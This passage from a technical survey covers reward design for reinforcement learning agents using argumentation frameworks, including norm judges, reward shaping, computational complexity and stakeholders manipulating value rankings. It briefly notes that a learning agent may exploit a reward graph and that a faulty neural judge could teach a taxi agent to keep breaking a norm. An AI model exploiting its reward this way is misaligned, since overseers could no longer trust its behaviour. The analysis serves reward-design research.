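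The arguments come from models of the stakeholders, an idea from an earlier advisory system called Jiminy. Suppose the agent drives a taxi, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm and creates an exception. It also contains the argument that the taxi is off duty, which attacks the exception. The police model contains arguments that also attack the exception, which apply if there is parking nearby or the road is high-speed. For each norm, the judge collects the arguments that hold in the current state, merges them into one graph and computes an extension. It returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

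Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city street beside an almost empty car park. "Parking nearby" defeats "the vehicle is a taxi", so the norm applies and the judge returns −1. In the thesis's example, "parking nearby" holds only if a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. With nine free spaces, the exception would apply and the judge would return 0.

The agent learns two sets of Q-values. $Q_R$ estimates the total task reward, and $Q_V$ estimates the total of the violation signals, so 0 is the best possible value. Alcaraz illustrates the resulting choice with a customer waiting near the car park. Picking the customer up earns a reward of 100, waiting reduces the reward, and the speed limit is 50 kph.

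| Action | $Q_R$ | $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 kph | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 kph | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 kph | 80 | −1 |

The agent uses *lexicographic selection*. It first keeps the actions with the highest $Q_V$, which leaves 30 and 50 kph, and then picks the one with the higher $Q_R$, so the taxi drives on at 50 kph. If every available action violates some norm, the agent chooses among those with the fewest expected violations.

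A simpler design would subtract a penalty $w$ from the task reward for each violation. Stopping would then be worth $100-w$ and driving at 50 kph would be worth 60, so the taxi would keep driving only if $w$ were above 40. A penalty of 50 would be enough here, but if another customer were worth 200, stopping would still earn 150 and the taxi would stop. A designer who knows the largest possible gain from a violation can set $w$ above it. If task rewards have no upper limit, as Alcaraz points out, no fixed penalty is guaranteed to prevent violations.

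Multiplying the reward by a fraction after each violation does not help either, because halving a reward of −10 raises it to −5, so the agent gains from the violation.

A drawback of strict priority is that the smallest difference in $Q_V$ overrides any difference in $Q_R$. Before learning has converged, an action with a true $Q_V$ of 0 may have an estimated value of −0.001, and the agent will then discard it. The thesis therefore offers a version with a tolerance $\delta$, which keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within $\delta$ of the best. In its example, action $a$ has $Q_V=0$ and $Q_R=10$, $b$ has $Q_V=-1$ and $Q_R=20$, and $c$ has $Q_V=-0.2$ and $Q_R=15$. Under strict priority, the agent picks $a$. With $\delta=0.3$, both $a$ and $c$ remain, and the agent picks $c$ because its $Q_R$ is higher. The tolerance applies separately at each decision, so small risks can add up over a journey.

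Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst $Q_V$. At 10%, the threshold in this example is −0.1 and only $a$ remains. But adding a fourth action with a $Q_V$ of −10 would lower the threshold to −1, even though the agent would never take that action. This would let $b$ back in, and the agent would commit a violation by choosing it for its higher $Q_R$.

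The agent's behaviour also depends on what it can observe. Suppose the car park has ten or more free spaces on half of all days, but the taxi's sensors do not count them. The agent's estimate of $Q_V$ for stopping will settle near −0.5, the average of the two verdicts. Under strict selection, it will then never stop, even on days when the graph allows it, so an auditor who read the graph correctly would still mispredict the agent.

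π-NoCCHIO partly avoids the need to retrain an agent after a successful challenge. During training, an operator can set a norm to on, off or left to the judge, and the setting becomes part of the state that the agent observes. The agent can then learn how to act under each setting, so a person can later switch off a norm without retraining the agent. This works only for norms that were part of the training. Since an intruder could also switch norms off, Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive ones without a switch.

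### Bonuses that cancel out

Unlike the later AJAR and π-NoCCHIO, *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Gao and Toni, 2014) uses a value-based framework (VAF). The VAF is used to advise simulated footballers, called takers, who try to win the ball from the opposing keepers. Each argument recommends an action under a condition, such as "tackle the ball if you are the closest taker to it". Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same taker or the same action to different takers.

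All these attacks are mutual, so without a ranking the grounded extension is empty and gives no advice. Gao and Toni assign a value to each type of argument and rank the values, with not letting the keepers hold the ball at the top. In their example with two takers, four arguments apply to the first taker: tackle the ball, mark keeper 2 (for two different reasons) and mark keeper 3. The only argument for the second taker is to mark keeper 3. Under the ranking, "tackle the ball" defeats the first taker's other arguments, including the only one that attacks the second taker's, so the accepted advice is for the first taker to tackle and the second to mark keeper 3. Gao and Toni prove that a non-empty grounded extension never contains arguments for two different actions by one agent or for the same action by two agents.

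To turn this advice into reward, they give each action a potential:

$$\Phi(s,a)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if an accepted argument recommends } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant, which they set to 2. At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus

$$F_t=\Phi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{-1}\,\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The second term removes the previous bonus. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent that follows the advice once gains 2 now and loses $2/0.9\approx 2.22$ at the next step. Discounted to the first step, that loss is $0.9\times 2.22=2$, which cancels the bonus.

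This is a form of potential-based reward shaping, which Gao and Toni credit to Ng and colleagues. The original version gives each state, rather than each action, a potential and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ at every step. Over $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the potential is zero where an episode ends. This theorem holds because shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

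Gao and Toni cite experimental evidence, rather than a proof, that the version with action potentials converges. It should behave similarly because everything in the same sum cancels except the bonus for the last action, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,a_T)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, that term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, but it could still influence the agent in a short episode.

Shaping can therefore help an agent find a good policy sooner, the stated aim of *Argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning* (Gao, 2014), but it cannot add values that the underlying reward lacks. If the task rewards Hal's agent only for leaving Carla's house undisturbed, advice to take the insulin may slow its learning, but the agent will still eventually learn to leave the house undisturbed. Gao and Toni regard this as a strength, because the agent can recover from bad advice but could not correct a hard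 constraint. To change what the agent ultimately does, a designer would have to drop the second term of $F_t$ and let the agent keep the bonus. The argument graph would then supply part of the actual reward, and further learning would not correct its mistakes.

### Undecided arguments

A strict ranking of the values can settle every argument. But AJAR and π-NoCCHIO have no such ranking, and Gao and Toni's ranking contains a tie, so all three need a rule for undecided arguments.

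The usual options are *sceptical* acceptance, which requires an argument to be in every preferred extension, and *credulous* acceptance, which requires it to be in at least one. Suppose the taxi company answers "parking nearby" with "the car park is closed", and the two arguments attack each other. One preferred extension contains "parking nearby" and the norm against stopping. The other contains "the car park is closed" and the taxi exception, which defeats the norm. When the taxi stops, a sceptical judge returns 0 because the norm is not in both extensions, while a credulous judge returns −1 because it is in one.

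π-NoCCHIO tries to avoid the choice with a ranking of the stakeholders. If the police rank above the taxi company, the judge deletes the attack by "the car park is closed", which leaves the norm standing. This ranking is weaker than the one in a VAF, because the judge consults it only when the norm is undecided. The taxi company's one-way attack on the norm succeeds however low the company ranks. The ranking also fails to break a tie if the highest-ranked stakeholder considers both arguments relevant. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as rejected, so the agent gets the benefit of the doubt and has no reason to avoid disputed situations.

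The choice between extensions can matter just as much for AJAR's ratio. In the dispute over how much insulin Carla has, the life-first audience was left with $\{A,B,D,G\}$ and $\{B,D,F,H\}$. If $F$, the danger to Carla, counts as a con and the two factual arguments are neutral, the first extension gives Hal 2/3 and the second gives 1/3. The grounded extension, $\{B,D\}$, gives 1/2 because the judge ignores both the argument for saving Hal and the danger to Carla, not because it balances them.

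Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) discuss a proposal to use sceptical acceptance for arguments about facts and credulous acceptance for arguments about what to do. The proposal is appealing because preferences do not affect whether a car park is open, but they may reasonably lead one traveller to take the train for comfort and another to take the plane for speed. But they object that credulous acceptance only shows that there is a choice and gives no reason to prefer one option. This is a practical problem for a learning agent because, if the judge gives the train and the plane the same reward, the agent's choice will depend on the task reward or chance.

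In Gao and Toni's method, an empty extension sets every potential to zero, and the agent learns from the ordinary reward alone. A 0 means different things in different systems. It is the best available score from π-NoCCHIO's judge, an absence of advice in Gao and Toni's method, and the worst score from AJAR's ratio. If a designer moved a graph from one system to another without changing the default, the agent would learn something different from every undecided case.

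### Training on an audience's ranking

Of these methods, only Gao and Toni's uses an audience-specific ranking of values. The values concern football tactics, and all the agents share one ranking that stays fixed throughout training. As of December 2026, no system from 2025 or 2026 seems to train an agent directly on a reward computed from an audience's ranking of moral values.

The closest recent work changes the ranking during training but does not put it into the reward. *Acting for the Right Reasons*, by Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), gives an agent a set of ranked moral reasons and derives from them a shield, a filter that allows only actions that fulfil the agent's obligations. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes how such an agent can learn the ranking from individual cases. In its example, the agent can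 hurry across a bridge to pull people out of the water, but might push others off the bridge on the way. A moral judge, which may be a person or a program, then indicates which duty should have come first, and the agent revises its ranking. Somebody who disagrees with a decision could therefore challenge the priority behind it. A large task reward also cannot override the filter, as it could a penalty.

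Other recent papers provide components that could be used to build a reward. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) defines numerical degrees of agreement between audiences with different rankings. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) gives each agent a framework based on that agent's values, and the collectively accepted arguments are those in every agent's grounded extension. For the two rankings in the insulin case, this intersection is $\{A,D\}$, which gives an AJAR ratio of 1. That is higher than the life-first audience's own reward of 2/3, because the property-first audience rejects $B$, the only con, which keeps it out of the intersection. A rule for finding common ground may therefore produce a more favourable reward than one of the parties would give.

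In 2024, *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* based the reward on the outcome of a debate between two artificial agents instead of using a value-based framework. Chaput (2026) continues AJAR's approach in *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés*, which presents a project for 2026 and 2027 on using argumentation to build and explain reward functions.

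A system that did train on an audience's ranking would run into difficulty because the right outcome of an attack may depend on the circumstances. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) study frameworks in which the same attack succeeds in one context and fails in another, for example under different regulations. They ask whether one fixed assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking for each context, can reproduce a given pattern of successes and failures. They find that it rarely can, and that the chance falls quickly as the number of contexts grows. This is because a ranking treats all arguments with the same value alike. If $B$'s attack on $A$ fails in some context because life outranks property there, every other attack by a property argument on a life argument must fail there too. A designer who wanted one of those attacks to succeed would have to relabel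 an argument or add a new one, and either change could alter the reward in other situations.

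## The cost of computing the verdict

A judge evaluates its graph after every action the agent takes, so a training run may need millions of evaluations. Computing what one audience accepts takes milliseconds, even with thousands of arguments, but checking whether every possible audience would accept a given argument can take hours.

### One audience

*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) describes a procedure that labels an argument IN if all its attackers are OUT, and OUT if at least one attacker is IN. In the insulin case, an audience that puts life first deletes $B$'s attack on $A$. $A$ and $D$ then have no attackers, so both are IN. $D$ attacks $C$, so $C$ is OUT, and $B$ is IN because $C$ is its only attacker. The arguments labelled IN are the accepted set, $\{A,B,D\}$.

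If a program keeps a count of each argument's attackers that are not yet OUT, it handles each attack only once. The running time is therefore proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, as Dunne and Bench-Capon note in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*. This puts the problem in P, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

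The same rules yield the grounded extension of any finite graph. Arguments in a conflict that no ranking resolves stay unlabelled. When a complete, strict ranking leaves only one preferred extension, the procedure finds that too, without extra computation.

### Several preferred extensions

Without such a ranking, a graph may have several preferred extensions, and the verdict becomes much harder to compute. The table gives the main results. The results for graphs without values also appear in the *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Argumentation and Applications* (Cocarascu, Doutre and colleagues, 2025).

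| Question about an argument | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | in P |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension (credulous acceptance)? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension (sceptical acceptance)? | $\Pi_2^p$-complete |
| Does an audience with a given strict ranking accept it? | in P |
| Does at least one strict ranking lead to its acceptance (subjective acceptance)? | NP-complete |
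| Does every strict ranking lead to its acceptance (objective acceptance)? | coNP-complete |

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For credulous acceptance, the certificate is an admissible set containing the argument. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so unless P equals NP, any algorithm for it takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. In coNP, the "no" answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time.

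Sceptical acceptance is harder still. It belongs to $\Pi_2^p$, the class of questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y?" where a program can check each pair quickly. In this case, the question is whether every admissible set without the argument can be extended to a larger admissible set. A counterexample is a preferred extension that lacks the argument. Verifying one requires showing that no larger admissible set contains it, which is itself coNP-complete.

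The choice between a sceptical and a credulous judge affects both the value of a reward and how much computation it takes. For π-NoCCHIO's judge, Alcaraz recommends the grounded extension because it is unique and can be computed in polynomial time.

### Why checking every audience is hard

Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that subjective acceptance is NP-complete by translating another problem, 3-SAT, into a value-based framework (VAF). A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes every bracket of a formula true. An example is

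$$(x \lor y \lor z)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot y\lor z)$$

The translation has three parts:

1. Each variable gets four arguments that attack one another in a ring: $p$ attacks $q$, $q$ attacks $r$, $r$ attacks $s$, and $s$ attacks $p$. For the variable $x$, $p$ and $r$ have the value "x is true", and $q$ and $s$ have the value "x is false".
2. Each bracket gets an argument $C_i$, and the whole formula gets an argument $\Phi$. Every $C_i$ attacks $\Phi$, and all of them share one further value.
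3. If a bracket contains $x$, the $p$ of $x$ attacks that bracket's argument. If it contains $\lnot x$, the $q$ of $x$ attacks it.

If an audience ranks "x is true" above "x is false", the attacks of $q$ on $r$ and of $s$ on $p$ fail, so $p$ and $r$ are accepted and defeat $q$ and $s$. Under the opposite ranking, $q$ and $s$ are accepted. Ranking the two values therefore amounts to choosing whether $x$ is true.

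The bracket arguments have the same value as $\Phi$, so their attacks on it succeed under every ranking. An audience can accept $\Phi$ only if other arguments defeat every bracket argument, which requires a choice of truth values that makes every bracket true. Conversely, if such a choice exists, $\Phi$ is accepted by an audience that ranks the values to match it and puts the shared value at the bottom. A fast test for subjective acceptance would therefore be a fast test for 3-SAT.

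The example formula produces 15 arguments and 7 values. These values can be strictly ranked in 5,040 ways, but only the eight combinations of truth values matter for $\Phi$. A formula with 50 variables would have about $10^{15}$ combinations, and a program might have to search a large share of them.

Dunne and Bench-Capon turn this into a proof about objective acceptance by adding a "test" argument that has the same value as $\Phi$ and $\Phi$ as its only attacker. Every audience accepts the test argument exactly when no audience accepts $\Phi$, that is, when the formula has no solution.

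Because of this result, a claim about a reward can be easier to refute than to confirm. Suppose a developer claims that an argument behind the reward holds under every ranking of values. A challenger can refute this with a single ranking under which the argument fails, and anyone can check that ranking in milliseconds. If the developer is right, there may be no comparably short proof, and a sceptic may have to repeat the whole search.

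A challenger may also want to know whether a particular disagreement decides the case. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values *critical* for an argument if some audience that ranks the first above the second accepts the argument, but no audience with the reverse preference does. In the insulin case, property over life is critical for $C$, the argument about replacing the insulin. Testing whether a pair is critical is $D^p$-complete. Problems in $D^p$ combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here the NP question is whether some audience with the first preference accepts the argument, and the coNP question is whether every audience with the reverse preference fails to accept it. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that looking for critical pairs is probably not worth the effort.

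They do not think this undermines VAFs, since a particular legal case or political decision involves few audiences even when it involves many values. If five stakeholder groups have stated their rankings, a judge can run the labelling procedure once for each group to determine whether all five accept an argument. That may be all the people affected need to know.

### Graphs that make the problem easier

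A simple attack structure reduces complexity much less in VAFs than in Dung's frameworks. Dunne's *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints* shows that credulous and sceptical acceptance in Dung's frameworks are in P for *bipartite* graphs, where the arguments can be split into two sets with no attacks within either set. But subjective acceptance in a VAF remains NP-complete even if the graph is a binary tree.

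The difficulty comes from arguments that share a value. If every argument had its own value, an audience could accept any argument by ranking its value first. When arguments share a value, raising one raises the others too, including some that may attack it. Dunne conjectured that the problem would become easy if at most two arguments shared each value. Kim and colleagues disproved this but found a fast method for cases where the graph is also bipartite.

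The four-argument insulin graph is such a case. By their result, $A$ is objectively acceptable if each attacker has a different value from $A$ and no audience would accept that attacker once all the arguments with $A$'s value are removed. $A$'s value is life, and its only attacker, $B$, has the value property. Removing the two life arguments leaves only $B$ and $C$, and $C$ defeats $B$ under any ranking because both have the value property. Every audience therefore accepts $A$, which can be established without checking each ranking.

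Kim and colleagues also draw a graph that links two arguments when one attacks the other or when they share a value. If this graph has bounded *treewidth*, meaning that it is close enough to a tree, both acceptance problems can be solved in linear time. But all the arguments with the same value are linked to each other, which is as far from a tree as possible. With 2,000 arguments and four values, some value covers at least 500 arguments, so the treewidth is at least 499, and trying all 24 rankings of the values would be far easier than using this method.

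In *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, Dunne regards trying every ranking by brute force as unreasonable from about 15 values, which have 1.3 trillion rankings. He looks instead at which values attack which. When these attacks form a tree, many rankings have the same effect on a given argument, so a program can treat them as one. This reduces the factor for the number of values $k$ from $k!$ to at most $2^k$, or 32,768 for 15 values, although the time now grows with the square of the number of arguments.

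### From one evaluation to a training run

Alcaraz computed the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks in an average of 6 milliseconds, using Python on a laptop processor. The agents in the thesis trained for 2 million steps, so a judge that ran one such computation per step would add 12,000 seconds, or about 3.3 hours, to training. The following table extends the calculation to a judge that tries every strict ranking at every step.

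| Rankings the judge tries | Number | Time per step | Time for 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed audience | 1 | 6 ms | 3.3 hours |
| All rankings of 3 values | 6 | 36 ms | 20 hours |
| All rankings of 5 values | 120 | 0.72 s | 17 days |
| All rankings of 7 values | 5,040 | 30 s | 1.9 years |
| All rankings of 10 values | 3,628,800 | 6 hours | 1,380 years |

Running several processors in parallel would shorten these times, and the judge could stop early whenever it found a ranking that rejected the argument. Neither would make the times in the last row practical if most of the arguments were objectively acceptable.

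Even for one audience, 3.3 hours is a rough estimate. π-NoCCHIO evaluates a separate graph for each norm, so three norms with graphs of this size would take about 10 hours. The time also depends on the shape of the graph, since the procedure stops as soon as neither rule adds a label. But the graphs Alcaraz used for training had at most four arguments, and the whole run of 2 million steps, including learning, took about 10 minutes.

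The 6 milliseconds also exclude the time needed to determine which arguments hold. That time is trivial if a program only has to compare a speed with a limit. Alcaraz also considers using a classifier or a large language model to extract facts from images or text, and warns that this takes more computation. At one second per step, the extraction alone would take 23 days, and processing the graph would add little to the total.

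Caching can remove most of the time spent evaluating the graph. As long as the attacks and the ranking stay fixed, the extension depends only on which arguments are active, so the judge can store the result for each set of active arguments and reuse it. In Alcaraz's simplest taxi simulation, the graph for the norm against stopping contains three other arguments. The vehicle is always a taxi, so only "not in service" and "parking nearby" vary, and four evaluations cover the entire run. Twenty arguments that vary independently could produce about a million sets, but an agent may encounter only a fraction of them. If it encountered 10,000 sets on the large graph, the judge would take one minute with caching instead of 3.3 hours without it.

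The cache has to be cleared whenever someone changes an attack or the ranking. Under the AJAR rule whose rewards change during training, the judge should store the extension rather than the reward. An auditor can also use the stored table, which lists every combination of arguments that came up in training and its verdict.

After training, the agent acts on its learned Q-values and no longer needs the judge. Alcaraz suggests removing the stakeholders' models from the deployed system, which keeps their contents private, and reconnecting them after an accident to work out which norms applied. If the developer logged the disputed states, this takes one evaluation per state, so an investigator could use a much slower method than would be practical during training.

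A developer could use the same division of labour for the harder question. The agent would train on one audience's ranking, and a program would later test all the rankings on the situations the trained agent meets. On the large graph, testing 1,000 different sets of active arguments would take 72 minutes with six values and 252 days with ten. If the test found an audience that rejected an important argument, the developer would know where the reward was open to dispute.

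### How solvers perform in practice

Complexity classes describe the worst case. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) provides evidence about more ordinary cases. Wallner (2026), in *ICCMA 2025*, announced the final scores of the 2025 edition, the latest with results, in February 2026. The competition dropped grounded extensions in 2021, and every task in the 2025 edition involves an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem.

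The organisers, Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, report in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* that they used 322 graphs with at least 100 arguments each and allowed 1,200 seconds of processor time per graph. A solver's score is its average time, counting 2,400 seconds for each graph on which it ran out of time. According to ICCMA's *Results and Data*, mu-toksia had the best score both for credulous acceptance under preferred extensions, at 88.2, and for sceptical acceptance, at 127.2. Given the penalty, it can have run out of time on at most 11 of the 322 graphs in the first task and 17 in the second.

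Those are good results for problems with such hard worst cases, especially as one of the graph generators was designed to make sceptical acceptance difficult. Many solvers reverse the kind of translation Dunne and Bench-Capon used. They turn the graph into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make the formula true.

A solver that needs a minute for a hard graph is fast enough for an investigation but far too slow to supply a reward at every step. Hand-built reward graphs are likely to be smaller and easier to solve than those in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). There is no comparable evidence about the cost of computing objective acceptance, because ICCMA has no track for value-based argumentation frameworks (VAFs).

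The competition rules also cover the evidence a solver can provide for its answer. In the main track, a solver that answers "yes" to a credulous question must supply an admissible set containing the argument. One that answers "no" to a sceptical question under preferred extensions can supply an admissible set that attacks the argument. Cocarascu and colleagues, whose proceedings include the rules, note that both kinds of witness can be checked in polynomial time. A person contesting a reward can also read the set to see which arguments decided the verdict. Such checks are needed, since the two competing solvers in the track for changing graphs disagreed on one sceptical question.

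### Approximate and neural solvers

ICCMA's heuristics track allows 60 seconds per graph, requires no witness and ranks solvers by the number of correct answers. FastAFGCN, which uses a graph neural network, answered 226 credulous questions correctly on the 322 graphs. Scallop, which also competed as an exact solver, answered 304 correctly. On sceptical acceptance under preferred extensions, FastAFGCN had 298 correct answers, Scallop had 291 and the best solver had 306. The scores do not separate wrong answers from missing ones, and the organisers had no reference answer for some questions.

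An approximate solver has little benefit for a judge that uses the grounded extension, since computing the exact answer takes milliseconds. It could save more time for a judge that uses preferred extensions on a large graph. But if 5% of the verdicts were wrong, 2 million steps would include 100,000 wrong verdicts, and these would not average out like random noise, because a fixed network makes the same mistake every time the same arguments are active. Suppose the network wrongly labels the norm against stopping as defeated whenever a taxi is beside a car park with free spaces. The taxi then receives 0 for every stop there and learns to keep stopping, although the published graph forbids it.

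The network would also bring back the problem that argument graphs were supposed to solve, because an auditor could read the graph and the verdict but could not trace one to the other. A challenger who proposed a new argument could compute its correct effect, but the reward would change only if the network's output changed too, and that depends on its weights. To check the network's verdict, somebody would have to run an exact solver, which is the computation the network was meant to avoid.

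A safer design would use the network only to propose an admissible set containing the argument. A short program can then check the set, and if the set passes, the judge can accept the argument. If the network proposes no valid set, the argument may still be acceptable, so the judge has to pass the case to an exact solver.

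## Manipulation by those who supply arguments and values

A judge that computes every verdict correctly can still give a rigged reward, because people supply the arguments, the attacks and the ranking of values, and some of them gain or lose by what the agent learns. They can lie about their ranking, hide an argument, invent one, or state the same one several times. A learning agent may also find ways to exploit a graph, but that is a separate problem.

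The developer could keep an audit log of every ranking and argument, who submitted it and when, and every reward the judge computed. This log would expose some of these tricks but not others.

### Merging several audiences

If stakeholders rank the values differently, the designer has to combine their views. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares two ways to do this. The first merges the rankings into one and uses it to decide which attacks succeed. The second applies each stakeholder's ranking separately to produce a *defeat graph*, which contains only the attacks that succeed under that ranking. It then merges the graphs, for example by keeping every attack that succeeds for a majority.

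Merging defeat graphs can produce a result that no ranking supports. Suppose a privacy argument attacks a safety argument, which attacks a comfort argument, which attacks the privacy argument. Three people rank the values as follows:

- privacy, comfort, safety
- safety, privacy, comfort
- comfort, safety, privacy

Only one attack succeeds for each person, and it is a different attack for each. No attack has a majority, so the merged graph has no attacks and all three arguments are accepted. A single ranking that blocked every attack would have to put safety above privacy, comfort above safety, and privacy above comfort, which is impossible. An auditor who asked which ranking justified the reward therefore could not be shown one.

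Lisowski and colleagues use cycles like this to prove that the problem affects every rule that keeps an attack when a fixed share of people keep it. They also use Arrow's theorem about voting to prove a broader result. Any rule that always returns a graph some ranking could produce has at least one of three defects: it can drop an attack that everyone keeps, it lets reports about one attack influence the decision on another, or it always copies the same person.

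Merging the rankings avoids this problem, since the result is a ranking. But the outcome can then depend on preferences that do not affect anyone's own defeat graph. In the paper's main example, three experts consider banning diesel cars to protect the environment. One objection, based on social fairness, is that artisans cannot afford new vehicles. The city could subsidise electric ones, but an economic argument against further spending defeats that proposal.

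The experts merge their rankings of the four values with the Borda rule, which here gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. Fairness ranks above the environment, so the artisans' objection defeats the ban.

The second expert's true ranking is economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure, which supports the ban. If this expert swaps the last two values, fairness drops to 4 points and ties with the environment. The example breaks this tie in favour of the environment, so the ban now stands. The swap leaves the expert's own defeat graph unchanged because no fairness argument attacks an infrastructure argument or the reverse. A log of defeat graphs would therefore not reveal the swap, and a log of rankings would record the swapped order without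 showing that it was insincere.

Lisowski and colleagues treat this swap as a problem for a third method rather than as a lie. In that method, people submit defeat graphs, software finds a ranking that fits each graph, and the Borda rule or another rule merges those rankings. The result always comes from a ranking. But both of the second expert's rankings fit the same graph, so whoever programs the choice between them decides whether the city bans diesel cars. Publishing that part of the program before anyone submits a graph would make it harder to abuse. The choice makes no difference if there are only two values, or if every pair of values has at least one attack between their arguments.

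### Lying about a ranking

The same kind of lie can reverse a reward. Suppose an agent controls a corridor camera in a care home, and three stakeholders rank privacy, safety, comfort and cost. The Borda points are as follows.

| | Privacy | Safety | Comfort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stakeholder, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second stakeholder | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third stakeholder | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
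| **Total** | **7** | **8** | **3** | **0** |
| First stakeholder, false | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total with the false ranking** | **7** | **6** | **4** | **1** |

The argument for leaving the camera on at night, that it detects falls, and the argument for turning it off, that it films the residents, attack each other. With honest rankings, safety comes first and only the argument for the camera is accepted. AJAR's reward is the ratio of accepted pros to all accepted pros and cons, so leaving the camera on earns 1. If the first stakeholder falsely ranks safety last, privacy comes first and leaving the camera on earns 0.

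The others might retaliate by ranking privacy last. If both submit the ranking safety, comfort, cost, privacy, then safety and comfort tie for first place at 6 points each, even though all three honestly rank comfort third.

Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, considers people who want the group's verdict on one decisive argument to match their own. If submitting a false ranking of values can produce a winner the liar prefers in an ordinary election, it can also change the verdict in some argument graph. To build that graph, Lisowski assigns the liar's favourite value to the decisive argument and adds an attacking argument that promotes the value that wins without the lie. Arguments for every value the liar prefers to that winner attack this attacker. When the lie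 moves one of those values to the top, the attacker is defeated and the decisive argument is accepted.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers election rules that always pick one winner from three or more options, any of which can win. It shows that every such rule is open to lies about preferences unless it is a dictatorship. Lisowski's result extends this to argument graphs and shows that they are more exposed to such lies than elections are. Even if one person always chooses the top value, others may lie about the rest of the order, because an attack between arguments for two lower-ranked values may decide the case.

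A false ranking of values cannot change an argument's status if that status is the same under every ranking. In the insulin case, both rankings of life and property support $A$, the argument that Hal may take the insulin, so nobody can overturn it by lying about values. Lying could still affect whether he has to replace the insulin. A majority vote is also safe from false rankings when there are only two values, because the only possible lie is to submit the opposite ranking, which can only help the side the voter opposes.

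As another defence, Lisowski suggests choosing a voting rule that makes a useful lie hard to compute. If finding such a lie in an election is NP-hard, finding one in an argument graph under the same rule is NP-hard too. One such rule is the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes. But this defence helps only when there are many values to rank. With four values there are 24 rankings, and a stakeholder can try them all in a spreadsheet.

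Keeping the other rankings secret until everyone has submitted one would be more useful. The first stakeholder in the care home needs to know roughly how the others will vote, and an audit log that anyone can read during the vote would show this. Publishing the log afterwards still lets people check the count.

When people submit defeat graphs instead of rankings, software can at least check that each graph is consistent. In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues test whether a set of graphs could come from one shared set of attacks and a ranking for each person. Suppose $X$ attacks $Y$ and $Z$, and $Y$ attacks $Z$. Someone reports that only $X$'s attack on $Z$ fails, so they must rank $Z$'s value above $X$'s. If they also rank $Y$'s value above $X$'s, $X$'s attack on $Y$ should fail. If they don't, $Y$'s value is below $Z$'s, and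 $Y$'s attack on $Z$ should fail. Both cases contradict the report, so no complete ranking fits it.

If the original attacks are known, this kind of check takes polynomial time. A failed check may mean that the person understood an argument differently, so Airiau and colleagues suggest responding with clarifying questions. A careful liar would pass the check. For example, the first stakeholder's false ranking in the care home is consistent.

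### Hiding and inventing arguments

People can also influence a verdict through the arguments they submit. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) look for conditions under which self-interested people do best by revealing everything they know. In their model, each person submits a set of arguments, and a judge pools them and computes the grounded extension.

In the dispute about heating a meeting room, suppose only the building manager knows the sensor was faulty ($d$), and the manager wants the heating to count as right ($a$). If the manager reveals $d$, the accepted set is $\{b,d\}$ and the heating counts as wasteful. If the manager hides it, the movement that the sensor registered ($c$) defeats the objection that nobody had booked the room ($b$), and the accepted set is $\{a,c\}$. If $a$ is a pro, $b$ is a con and the others are neutral, hiding $d$ raises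 AJAR's ratio from 0 to 1.

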